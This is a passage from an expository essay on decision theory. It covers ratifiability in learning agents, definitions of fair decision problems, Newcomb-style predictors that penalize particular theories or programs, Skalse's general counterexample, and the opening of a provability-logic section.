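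They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner still takes is a best action given that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing meets this condition, so a learner that keeps exploring cannot settle on one-boxing, even though one-boxing pays more.

In their version of Death in Damascus, Death knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of each random choice. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. Some learners, such as "epsilon-greedy" ones, still cannot converge to it. They take the action that currently looks best almost every time and occasionally try another, so they never choose the two cities with equal probability.

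A "softmax" learner, whose probabilities vary smoothly with its estimates, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version where dying in Aleppo is less bad than dying in Damascus and the best policy is to choose Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they constructed a three-action environment in which softmax learners almost surely never settle, because they drift away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they come near it.

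*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that compares whole policies instead of single actions. An infra-Bayesian agent can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities to them, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

One of their tests was a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor read the agent's probability of one-boxing, and the researchers varied its accuracy from 50% to 100%. Over 1,000 episodes at each setting, the agent one-boxed when the accuracy was above 55% and two-boxed below that, which is the best policy in both ranges. The researchers had given the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so they were testing how it chooses, not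 whether it can learn. They also report that it behaved optimally in Death in Damascus, but they give no figures.

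## Penalties for who the agent is, and definitions of a fair problem

Death goes wherever the agent is going, whatever theory the agent follows. Other imaginary predictors are less even-handed. In the 2012 forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT*, the pseudonymous author drnickbone describes a variant of Newcomb's problem called Discrimination. The transparent box contains $1,000 as usual. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it detects that the agent runs timeless decision theory (TDT), and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. As a program, the problem looks like this:

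```
def U():
    opaque = 0 if runs_TDT(A) else 1000000
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

The function `runs_TDT` checks which theory the agent's code follows. The contents of the opaque box do not depend on what the agent chooses, so each kind of agent has its own row of payoffs:

| | Take the opaque box only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
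| TDT agent | $0 | $1,000 |
| Any other agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

No choice can move an agent from one row to the other. In both rows, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so every agent should take both. TDT also recommends taking both, because the money here does not depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure. If every agent does so, TDT agents get $1,000 and all other agents get $1,001,000. The $1,000,000 gap is not evidence that any agent chose better than another.

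Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) includes a similar predictor that hates followers of an invented theory called Q. It inspects the agent at 7 a.m. and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds a Q-follower. Everyone takes both boxes, including the Q-followers, because they would gain nothing by leaving the transparent box. One could just as easily invent a predictor that hates causal decision theorists.

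An agent can still choose badly when a predictor penalizes it for what it is. A TDT agent that took only the opaque box in Discrimination would get nothing, and it would have lost the $1,000 through its own choice. A commenter on drnickbone's post makes the same point with a version of Newcomb's problem that also gives $1 billion to any CDT agent. A TDT agent could not get the billion, but it should still choose so that it gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. The commenter says that in unfair problems, winning as much as possible is different from winning the most out of all possible agents.

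### Prizes for a way of thinking

A predictor might also care about how the agent reaches its choice. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, box A contains $1,000 and box B contains $2,000. A superintelligence that can read your thoughts will kill your daughter unless you choose by picking the label that comes first alphabetically. Taking box A to save her does not work, because you would be choosing by the consequences. Most people could not save her, but an AI that could edit its own code might do so by adding an exception that made it choose alphabetically for one hour.

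In a milder version, box A contains $1,000,000 if and only if a predictor believes that you will choose alphabetically. If box B still contains $2,000, agents that don't choose alphabetically should take box B. Unlike in Discrimination, the best box now depends on the kind of agent. But an agent that chooses by the consequences still cannot get the million just by taking box A.

Yudkowsky calls an agent reflectively inconsistent if it wishes it had a different decision algorithm. The Alphabetical Box makes any agent that thinks about consequences reflectively inconsistent, but that is little reason to adopt the alphabetical rule. Yudkowsky and Soares note that we already know the rule is bad from its results in most other problems. So an agent's wish for a different algorithm shows a fault in its own algorithm only if the problem is fair.

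Yudkowsky begins by calling a problem fair if doing worse on it than other agents reflects badly on an agent's rationality. This definition captures what we want "fair" to mean, but people who disagree about what is rational cannot use it to settle their argument.

Requiring that the agent do worse in the long run and foresee this does not help, because an agent can meet both conditions without choosing badly. Suppose a gene makes people likely to chew gum and also prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, abscesses kill 89% of those who chew gum and 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk for both groups. But most gum-chewers have the gene, so as a group they die more often than other people, and they can know this in advance.

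### What the outcome may depend on

Yudkowsky therefore looks at a problem's mechanism, which is the rule that works out each agent's outcome, and classifies problems by the facts about the agent that the rule uses:

- In an action-determined problem, the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except acts it has already performed.
- In a decision-determined problem, the outcome depends on nothing about the agent except what it chooses or would choose in that problem, so predictions of the choice may count.
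- In an algorithm-invariant problem, agents that make the same choice get the same payoff, whichever algorithm produced the choice.

Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, because a rule that uses the agent's act could use the agent's choice instead. Every decision-determined problem is also algorithm-invariant. Yudkowsky treats "decision-determined" and "algorithm-invariant" as nearly the same, but algorithm-invariance is the weaker condition, taken literally. If a predictor paid blue-eyed people more, whatever their algorithms, the problem would be algorithm-invariant but not decision-determined, because payoffs would depend on eye color.

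The choice must also be one the agent faces in the problem itself. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she expects would two-box in Newcomb's problem. The forum post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* discusses a similar case called Newcomb's Revenge. You may take or leave $1,000, and you also get $1,000,000 if you would have two-boxed in the ordinary problem. CDT agents get $1,001,000 and FDT agents get $1,000. Neither case is decision-determined, because the $1,000,000 depends on a choice the agent is not facing.

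The definitions refer to the mechanism because the record of past results can be misleading. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two vaccines that make people ill for a while. Almost everyone has chosen vaccine A and been ill for a week. A few people have chosen vaccine B, and all of them were ill for a month. Everyone who made the same choice got the same result, so the problem looks decision-determined and vaccine A looks like the better choice. But suppose there are two genotypes:

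| | Vaccine A | Vaccine B |
|---|---|---|
| First genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a month |
| Second genotype | Ill for a week | Ill for a day |

By coincidence, everyone who tried vaccine B had the first genotype. If nobody knows this, nobody is foolish to choose vaccine A. If everyone knows it, people with the second genotype are foolish to choose vaccine A, even though they make the same choice as sensible people with the first genotype and are ill for just as long. The record does not show this difference, but the mechanism uses the genotype, so the problem is not decision-determined.

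A record of outcomes can also make a decision-determined problem look like it isn't one. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box with 90% probability for anyone who is going to take only that box. Some one-boxers will get the million and others nothing, but the problem is still decision-determined because every one-boxer has the same 90% chance.

In a decision-determined problem, each choice leads to one outcome or one lottery, which is the same for every agent. The formal version of this condition is called extensionality. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria who knows all these outcomes and always makes the choice with the best one. In Newcomb's problem, Gloria takes one box. No agent can do better than Gloria in a decision-determined problem that she fully understands. Similarly, no agent can do better than a CDT agent in action-determined problems, but Gloria can do better than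 a CDT agent in other decision-determined problems.

### Sorting the examples

The three definitions sort the examples as follows:

| Problem | Facts about the agent that affect the outcome | Action-determined | Decision-determined | Algorithm-invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a lottery ticket | Whether it buys one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem | Its choice, including as predicted | No | Yes | Yes |
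| Death in Damascus | Its choice, including as predicted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two vaccines | Its choice and genotype | No | No | Yes |
| Newcomb's problem with Nozick's coin clause | Its choice and whether it tosses a coin | No | No | No |
| Discrimination | Its choice and theory | No | No | No |
| Alphabetical Box | Its choice and its way of choosing | No | No | No |

In the programs for Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus, U uses the agent only by calling A() and taking the result. This makes both problems decision-determined. They are not action-determined, because the first call happens before the agent acts.

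Death in Damascus therefore treats every agent the same, even though every agent dies. Fairness in this sense means that any difference in results comes from a difference in choices, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can win. The $1,000 that some agents waste on the journey can therefore count against their theories. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, likewise favours a theory that recommends dying in the more pleasant city.

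The problem changes if Death can foresee some ways of choosing better than others. In one of Schwarz's cases, Death could foresee the merchant's coin and any settled decision, but not how a CDT agent would break a tie. Two agents might then go to the same city, one because it had settled on it and the other because it broke a tie that way. The first would be sure to die, while the second would have an even chance of living. The problem would no longer be algorithm-invariant, so the second agent's better prospects would not show that its theory was better.

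Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem had a similar flaw, because a footnote leaves the opaque box empty for anyone expected to toss a coin. Someone who thinks it over and takes one box gets $1,000,000, but someone who takes one box because a coin landed heads gets nothing. Yudkowsky concludes that the original problem is not decision-determined. He therefore assumes either that you have no coin or that the predictor can foresee how it will land.

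Another way to repair the problem is to count tossing the coin as a third choice. With a fair coin, this choice would pay $0 half the time and $1,000 the other half, or $500 on average. Everyone who chose to toss would face the same lottery, so the problem would be decision-determined again. How we classify a problem can therefore depend on whether we describe something like a coin toss as what the agent chose or as how it chose.

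### The dispute over Newcomb's problem

One-boxers often ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Gibbard and Harper reply that a good predictor who "rewards predicted irrationality richly" will make irrational people rich. On this view, one-boxers are no wiser than people who win a prize for believing that the sky is green.

Gibbard and Harper also argue that the taunt has an absurd consequence. Suppose you can look inside the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 as well. Of a million people tested, 10,000 found $1 million in the box, and only 100 of those also took the $1,000. The taunt seems to imply that you should leave the $1,000 even when you already have the million. Yudkowsky accepts that you should leave it, and replies that we could never change our minds if we rejected every theory whose advice looks absurd according to our present theory.

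*Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis, 1981) also defends two-boxing. Lewis says that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. He then asks whether one-boxers must at least agree that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, and regretfully concludes that they need not.

The argument imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave the million if and only if he predicts the choice that EDT condemns. Let *P*₁ be the probability of the million if you take one box, and *P*₂ the probability if you take both. With the usual payoffs, EDT condemns one-boxing if *P*₁ is less than *P*₂ + 0.001, and two-boxing if it is greater. There are three cases:

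1. If EDT condemns one-boxing, the predictor fills the box for one-boxers. Then *P*₁ is close to 1 and *P*₂ is close to 0, so EDT recommends one-boxing.
2. If EDT condemns two-boxing, the predictor fills the box for two-boxers. Then *P*₁ is close to 0 and *P*₂ is close to 1, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
3. If EDT condemns neither, the predictor never leaves the million. Then both probabilities are close to 0, and EDT condemns one-boxing because it gives up $1,000 for nothing.

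Each case contradicts itself, because announcing a big enough reward for a choice makes EDT recommend that choice. Nobody could therefore convincingly announce such a policy. EDT agents could still lose to a predictor who surprised them or who punished them for their theory. But they could not knowingly give up a million by following their own theory, the way CDT agents do in Newcomb's problem. Lewis calls the dispute a standoff, because each side can consistently hold its view of what the one-boxers' riches prove.

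Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's predictor punishes agents for being two-boxers, not for being rational. An agent can get the million by predictably taking one box, whether it decides by some theory or by alphabetical order. They accept that an agent can't choose which decision procedure it runs, but find it odd to claim that it can't choose what it does. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* draws the same contrast. It can be reasonable to envy someone's genes if a predictor pays for genes, but not to envy a choice you could make yourself.

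Greene thinks that the predictor rewards one-boxing rather than irrationality, and that a predictor who rewarded irrationality would create a very different problem. If causal theorists are right about what is rational, Greene says, they should accept that rational agents end up poorer. They can still say that one-boxing is irrational and that one-boxers end up richer, but they cannot say that one-boxers end up richer because one-boxing is irrational.

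### Choices and opportunities

Wells gives a more careful causal defence, which doesn't depend on the predictor's motives, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. In a case called Bluecomb, an observer looks at you and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you have blue eyes. Every month a blue-eyed agent takes only that box and usually gets $1,000,000, while a green-eyed agent takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. The blue-eyed agent is richer only because of better opportunities, and forgoes $1,000 every month by leaving the second box.

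Wells contrasts this with a box that contains either a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, depending on a fair coin toss. You can take the box for nothing or pay $3,000 for it. On average, someone who takes it for nothing gains $1,000 a month and someone who pays loses $2,000. Both have the same opportunities, so the second person is poorer only because of bad choices.

According to Wells, Newcomb's problem is like Bluecomb. If the predictor scans your brain for a neural property that one-boxers usually have and two-boxers usually lack, only people with that property can get the million.

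The comparison depends on what the scan detects. If someone with the property would find a full box even when about to take both boxes, the money depends on the property and not on the choice. The problem is then no longer decision-determined, and it resembles the gum-chewing gene case. But if the predictor works out the choice, perhaps by simulating you, the only two-boxers who find a full box are those whose choice it predicted wrongly.

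A causal theorist can answer that even a perfect simulation is finished before you choose, so you can no more control its result than your eye colour. Yudkowsky agrees that a CDT agent has to see it this way. The two sides disagree about whether a choice that someone has already predicted should count as part of the agent's circumstances or as something the agent does.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues against the claim that two-boxers had no opportunity to get more than $1,000. In a Frankfurt case, someone would force the agent's choice if the agent were about to choose otherwise, but never needs to. Philosophers who use these cases typically say that the agent had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this cannot also excuse two-boxers on the grounds that they had no opportunity to get more. Causal theorists can avoid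 this conclusion by rejecting the usual account of Frankfurt cases.

Causal theorists can also object that decisions are for producing good effects through acts, so a predictor that responds to a decision in any way except through the resulting act is as arbitrary as one that pays people for their beliefs about the sky. Yudkowsky answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are stranded in a desert, and a selfish driver will rescue you only if she expects you to pay her $100 when you reach home. The rescue would cost her $20. You cannot lie convincingly, so if you are not going to pay, she leaves you there. The driver responds to your future choice because her profit depends on it, not because she wants to reward or punish a way of thinking.

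This is a good answer to the charge that such problems are always arbitrary. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it does not show that ordinary life is decision-determined. Some people blush more easily than others, and some wrongly believe that they will pay. A real driver would respond partly to these differences and partly to what you were actually going to do.

### Which problems count as fair

If only action-determined problems are fair, causal theorists are right to call Newcomb's problem unfair, and no rival can beat CDT in a fair problem. But this standard also excuses CDT agents for paying to flee to Aleppo or refusing to pay $1 for an even chance of survival. It excludes every situation in which other people respond to a good guess about what we will do. Yudkowsky adds that CDT still gives advice in problems that don't suit it, including the advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

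If all decision-determined problems are fair, Newcomb's problem counts against CDT. But causal theorists are right that giving agents prizes for their theory, their genes or thinking alphabetically proves nothing about how to choose. They are also right that Newcomb's problem is unfair if we keep Nozick's coin clause. Algorithm-invariance alone would be too weak a standard of fairness, because Bluecomb meets it and is still unfair.

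A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* proposes a different standard, under which a problem is unfair if it punishes people for choosing the most useful option. Newcomb's problem is clearly unfair by this standard if an option's usefulness depends on what it causes, as the commenter holds. This assumes that CDT is right about which option is most useful, so it is unlikely to convince a one-boxer. But one-boxers also make an assumption when they count a predicted choice as the agent's own doing.

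Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent is not mistaken about its situation and nothing about the agent affects the result except what it does in that problem. By this standard, Newcomb's problem is fair, but it would be unfair if the predictor scanned an agent's brain and punished the agent for following CDT. They admit that no decision theory does best in every setting, because someone can always design a problem that punishes the followers of a particular theory.

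The post *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends leaving such problems out by appealing to symmetry. For every predictor that gives $1,000,000 only to CDT agents, we can imagine one that gives the same amount only to FDT agents. If we give both problems equal weight, they cancel out, and only the fair problems can separate the theories. This works for an abstract comparison, but the weights need not be equal in a world where more predictors penalize one theory's agents than another's.

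Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in fair problems, and that they have not found an intuitively fair one in which it loses. They also say that fairness still lacks a satisfactory formal definition. One difficulty is that a predictor can ignore who the agent is and still penalise whichever choice a copy of an FDT agent would make.

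## Penalties for matching the output of a named procedure

Discrimination is unfair because its predictor checks which theory the agent follows. In the same post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, drnickbone describes two problems whose predictor makes no such check. The predictor works out what a TDT agent would choose and fills the boxes accordingly, whoever the player is. The player's winnings then depend only on which box or boxes the player takes, but TDT agents still end up poorer than everyone else.

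### A million dollars for TDT and slightly more for everyone else

In Problem 1, the transparent box contains $1,000 as usual. Before the player arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this same problem. If the simulated agent takes only the opaque box, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in it. If the simulated agent takes both boxes, the predictor leaves it empty. The predictor tells the player all of this except what the simulated agent chose. The program differs from the one for Newcomb's problem in a single call:

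```
def U():
    prediction = TDT()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == 1 else 0
    choice = A()
    if choice == 1:
        return opaque
    return opaque + 1000
```

Here TDT() is the choice that TDT makes when its task is this environment.

If the player is a TDT agent, the simulation ran the player's own procedure on the same task, so the two choices must match. Taking one box therefore yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, as in Newcomb's problem, so the agent takes one box.

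The opaque box is therefore full whoever is playing. A CDT agent takes both boxes without working this out, and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can retrace TDT's reasoning and conclude that the box is full. Its own choice is no further evidence about the simulation, so it takes both boxes too. TDT agents get only $1,000 less with these payoffs, but the predictor could put almost $1,000,000 in the transparent box. TDT agents would still take one box, and everyone else would get nearly twice as much.

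A TDT agent can understand all this and still be unable to use it. If it reasoned that the opaque box must be full and took both boxes, the simulated agent would have done the same, and the opaque box would be empty. Switching to CDT on hearing the announcement wouldn't help either, because the simulated agent would have switched too.

According to drnickbone, Problem 1 is at least as fair as Newcomb's problem, and by Yudkowsky's definitions it is fairer. The program calls A only once, after filling the opaque box, so nothing about the agent except its act affects the outcome. The problem is therefore action-determined, which Newcomb's problem is not, as well as decision-determined and algorithm-invariant. Every agent gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both, but only because TDT takes one box. If TDT took both, the payoffs would be $0 and $1,000.

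Some commenters on the post objected that TDT agents do not face the same problem as everyone else, because they alone cannot rule out being the simulated agent. This is true, but the definitions do not account for it because they concern how the environment determines a payoff, not what the agent can know.

TDT agents could do as well as other agents by taking both boxes, since nobody could then get more than $1,000. The 2015 forum post *Identity and quining in UDT* argues that the correct decision theory, whatever it turns out to be, will do this when the predictor simulates that theory. In the post's example, a programmer is about to build an agent for the problem, and the predictor will simulate the correct theory whatever the programmer builds. If the programmer knows that this theory takes both boxes, they know that the opaque box will be empty and that an agent that took only that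 box would get nothing. But this argument assumes that the correct theory takes both boxes. If it took one box instead, its followers would each get $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than they get by taking both.

### Changing the name in the environment

If the predictor simulates a CDT agent instead, the simulated agent takes both boxes and the opaque box is empty. Every sensible player then takes both boxes as well, for $1,000:

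| | Predictor simulates TDT | Predictor simulates CDT |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| CDT agent | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

CDT agents do at least as well as TDT agents in both columns, but Yudkowsky and Soares would compare them differently. They imagine someone who has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl, their CDT agent, might win. They think we should compare Fiona's result in "act differently from Fiona" with Carl's in "act differently from Carl". Here, that means comparing the $1,000,000 a TDT agent gets in the TDT version with the $1,000 a CDT agent gets in the CDT version.

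Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no principled, general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. In Problem 1, for example, changing the name from TDT to CDT also removes $1,000,000 from the opaque box for every player, so the two versions are not obviously the same game with the roles reversed.

A commenter on drnickbone's post suggests treating both theories alike by having the predictor toss a coin, then simulate a CDT agent on heads and a TDT agent on tails. The opaque box is then full half the time, so TDT agents, who take only that box, average $500,000. CDT agents take both boxes and average $501,000.

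CDT agents come out ahead, but not because their theory serves them well. Consider how each theory's followers do under each combination of recommendations:

| | The other theory takes one box | The other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| This theory takes one box | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| This theory takes both | $501,000 | $1,000 |

A theory's followers average $499,000 more if it recommends one box, whatever the other theory recommends. CDT recommends both boxes, which costs its own followers $499,000 and TDT agents $500,000. The commenter concludes that in such problems the best that one agent can do may fall short of the best that anyone can do, and that unfairness is not exactly the relevant feature.

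### Ten boxes

The CDT version shows that putting a theory's name into Problem 1 does not always make its followers do worse than other agents. Problem 2 is more general. There are ten boxes, numbered 1 to 10, and the player must take exactly one. The predictor simulates a TDT agent many times on this problem, finds the box that the agent is least likely to take, and puts $1,000,000 in it. If several boxes tie, the predictor uses the lowest-numbered one.

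A TDT agent wins only when it takes the box it was least likely to take. As in the box game, it does best by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, the money goes into box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of winning, worth $100,000 on average.

Any other agent can follow the same reasoning and take box 1, which wins the $1,000,000 for certain. A TDT agent can't do this, because if it always took box 1, boxes 2 to 10 would tie at zero probability of being chosen, and the predictor would put the money in box 2. Adding more boxes lowers a TDT agent's chance of winning further, while other agents still win every time.

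In the box game, the predictor studied the player, and no one could do better than choosing at random. In this problem, TDT agents still can't do better than that, but because they choose at random, all other agents can work out where the money is.

That depends on the rule for ties. A commenter points out that if the predictor can only estimate the probabilities, by counting how often the simulated agent takes each box, it will almost never find an exact tie. Chance will decide which box is taken least often, so the money is equally likely to be in any box and nobody can do better than 10%. However, the predictor could examine the agent's program and prove that the probabilities are equal, or it could treat the boxes as tied whenever the counts do not differ significantly. In the second case, a TDT agent could favour box 1 very slightly and the boxes would still count as tied, so its chance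 of winning would be a little over 10%.

Another commenter replaces TDT with an arbitrary theory called XDT. Followers of XDT have at most a 10% chance of finding the money, while any other agent with enough computing power can find it by simulating XDT.

### A problem for any theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a simpler recipe that also works against any theory XDT. You may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. You know that the opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise.

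Skalse assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one act, which leaves three cases:

| XDT permits | Opaque box contains | A follower of XDT gets | The best available choice gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the top two rows, an agent that does the opposite of what XDT recommends gets $1,000 more than XDT's followers.

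The bottom row needs more care. If XDT permits either box, then it permits the opaque one, so the opaque box is empty. A follower who takes it with probability *q* gets (1 − *q*) × $1,000 on average. A follower who is certain to take the transparent box gets $1,000, and nobody can do better. But XDT equally allows its followers to take the empty box, so following XDT is not enough to guarantee the best result. (Skalse's paper mixes up the boxes at this point. It says that if XDT allows an agent to take the opaque box with certainty, that box will contain $2,000 and nobody can beat such an agent. By the paper's own rule the box is empty, and the agent gets nothing. The conclusion does not depend on this slip.)

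One could repair XDT by adding that its followers should take the transparent box whenever XDT permits either. This works in the original environment, but the repaired theory has its own environment. If it permits only the transparent box there, the opaque box contains $2,000, and its followers miss it. A commenter on drnickbone's post compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent and computable set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. You can add that sentence as an axiom, but the larger set still leaves another true sentence unproved.

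Tossing a coin does not help XDT's followers either. If XDT prescribes taking the opaque box half the time, it permits taking that box, so the box is empty and they average $500.

The recipe penalizes the familiar theories in different ways. In the environment aimed at EDT, an EDT agent that knows its own theory treats its choice as evidence of what EDT permits. Taking the opaque box would prove that the box was empty, so the agent takes the transparent one. The opaque box is therefore full, and a CDT agent that works this out gets $2,000.

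In the environment aimed at CDT, a CDT agent has the same kind of trouble as in Damascus. If *q* is its probability that the opaque box is full, that box has a causal value of *q* × $2,000, against $1,000 for the transparent one. Then:

- If *q* is above 1/2, CDT permits only the opaque box, so that box is empty.
- If *q* is below 1/2, CDT permits only the transparent box, so the opaque box is full.
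- If *q* is exactly 1/2, CDT permits either, so the opaque box is empty.

No value of *q* is consistent with what it implies about the box. CDT's recommendation depends on the agent's beliefs, so the environment's definition must specify a set of beliefs as well as a theory, and Skalse adjusts the recipe accordingly.

Skalse's problem doesn't contradict the earlier result that nobody can do better than a CDT agent in action-determined problems. The problem is action-determined, because the agent affects the payoff only by taking a box, but the result holds only if the agent knows what its acts would cause. To know that here, a CDT agent would first have to know what CDT permits, which is the question it is trying to answer.

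Similarly, no program can match Gloria, the imaginary agent who always makes the choice with the best outcome, in every decision-determined problem. If one could, an environment could run that program and attach the worst outcome to whichever choice it returned. The program's choice would then have to be both the best and the worst, which is impossible. For any one problem, though, some program makes the best choice.

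Skalse also points out that causal theorists cannot blame this loss on unequal opportunities, as they do in Newcomb's problem, because the boxes contain the same amounts for every player. The problem only requires computing what XDT permits, not predicting what the player will do, and this computation must be possible if anyone is to follow XDT.

### One environment for all agents, or one for each

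An agent can lose in Skalse's problem and in Death in Damascus, but the two losses differ in the order of "every" and "some":

- **A problem every agent loses:** there is some environment in which every agent gets a bad outcome.
- **Problems aimed at named procedures:** for every procedure, there is some environment in which it does worse than some other agent.

In symbols, with U(A) again standing for A's outcome in environment U and G for the set of good outcomes, the two statements are:

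∃U ∀A: U(A) ∉ G

∀A ∃U ∃B: U(B) is better than U(A)

In the upper statement, we fix the environment before considering any agent, whereas in the lower one we start with a procedure and build an environment for it. A different procedure may therefore need a different environment. The recipes above show how to build these environments, but a formal proof needs an exact definition of a procedure.

Neither statement implies the other. The fact that Death catches everyone does not show that any agent ever does better than another. And even if each procedure does worse than another agent in some environment, there may be no environment in which they all lose.

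The two-door environments, with their $1,000 prize, illustrate the difference. The predictor may base its forecast on the player, program A, or program B. Suppose A always opens the left door and B always opens the right. If the environment names A or B, a third program, C, opens the door that the named program does not. If it names neither, C opens the left door.

| Agent | Differ from your own prediction | Differ from A | Differ from B |
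|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| C | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A gets nothing in either "differ from your own prediction" or "differ from A", and it could not have done better in either by following a different rule. If A always opened the right door, the predictor would put the money behind the left one. When A is the player, the two environments are the same program, because the first determines which door to leave empty by running the player and the second does so by running A.

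So A cannot tell from its own results which of the two problems it is in, however many times it plays. The results differ only when another agent takes A's place. B opens the right door and gets nothing in "differ from your own prediction" but $1,000 in "differ from A". Someone who can read the environment's program can tell the problems apart without a trial by checking whether it runs the player or always runs A.

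C looks like the best of the three programs only because the table has no column for "differ from C". In that environment, C would open the left door and get nothing, while B would get $1,000. Making A more sophisticated would not help, because the environment that names A would then run the more sophisticated program.

### Copies with a trivial difference

A small change to a program might let it escape a penalty aimed at that program. A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagines TDT-prime, which differs from TDT only in some irrelevant detail that stops the predictor from treating it as a duplicate, and thinks it would take both boxes in Problem 1 and get $1,001,000. Another commenter replies that the predictor's opinion makes no difference, since the boxes are full either way. The outcome depends on whether TDT-prime can tell that its choice is separate from the simulated agent's.

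Not every change to the code would achieve that. A program that converted all sums of money into yen before deciding might still be able to prove that its choice must match the simulated agent's. If so, it would take one box, like TDT.

In one example, two TDT programs called Alice and Bob have identical code except for a comment, a line that gives the program's name and has no effect when the program runs. Both programs can read their own code, and the predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice finds no difference between the simulated code and its own, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Bob notices the different comment, concludes that it is not the simulated program, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

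Programs that tell themselves apart so easily might stop cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two TDT agents cooperate if each regards the other's choice as tied to its own. If a comment can break that tie, Alice and Bob may both defect, and each would cooperate only with exact copies of itself.

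The reply is that Alice and Bob are in matching positions in the prisoner's dilemma but not in Problem 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, each faces a program that differs from itself only in a comment, so the same reasoning leads both to cooperate. In Problem 1, Alice faces a simulation of itself, while Bob faces a simulation of another program, so Bob can take both boxes without implying that Alice does too. Bob should therefore check whether their choices are linked, given the task each faces, and not just whether Alice is the same kind of program.

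This answers the worry about cooperation. It also means TDT programs can gain by noticing such differences. If Alice and Bob both ignored their comments, each would get $1,000,000 in Problem 1. If they take the comments into account, Bob gets $1,001,000 and Alice still gets $1,000,000.

But the escape works only for Bob. Alice still gets less than Bob or any CDT agent, and a predictor that simulated Bob would put Bob at a disadvantage instead. Bob chooses differently from Alice in this environment, so it counts as a different procedure, however similar the code, and is one of the agents that do better than Alice when the environment targets Alice.

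The objection does show that the phrase "a TDT agent" is ambiguous when describing what the predictor simulates. Many programs could follow TDT, and drnickbone raises the possibility that no single algorithm should be called TDT. If the predictor publishes the code it simulated, the ambiguity disappears, and each version of TDT has its own matching problem.

Instead of publishing the code, the predictor might reveal only that it simulated one TDT program picked at random from a large collection. Bob can no longer rule out being the simulated program. Let *r* be the probability that Bob is that program, and suppose Bob treats its choice as tied only to that of an exact copy. Taking one box instead of two then raises by *r* the chance that the opaque box is full, at a cost of $1,000. Bob should therefore take one box if *r* × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which is true when *r* is above 0.1%.

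Now suppose the collection contains 2,000 programs that differ only in their comments, so *r* is 0.05%. If each one treats itself as separate from the rest, each takes both boxes. The simulated program does too, so the opaque box is empty and they all get $1,000. But the programs are in matching positions, as Alice and Bob were in the prisoner's dilemma. If they account for this, they all take one box and get $1,000,000, while a CDT agent in the same environment gets $1,001,000.

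## The proof that every procedure has such a problem, and what can still be optimal

Skalse's recipe works against any theory, but it assumes that the theory gives a definite answer in a problem that refers to the theory. Benja Fallenstein removed that assumption by turning drnickbone's argument into a theorem about exactly defined procedures. More encouragingly, Fallenstein also proved that for any one fair problem, a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) finds the best choice if we give it the right additional axiom.

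### Provability as a symbol

Both theorems use provability logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes as a tool for studying what theories of arithmetic can express about their own proofs. The theory here is Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can express statements about what a program does or what PA can prove.

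The language contains the usual symbols ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or), → (if… then) and ↔ (if and only if), with ⊤ for a true sentence and ⊥ for a false one. It adds a box, □, which means "PA proves that". So □⊥ means that PA proves a falsehood such as 0 = 1, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent.

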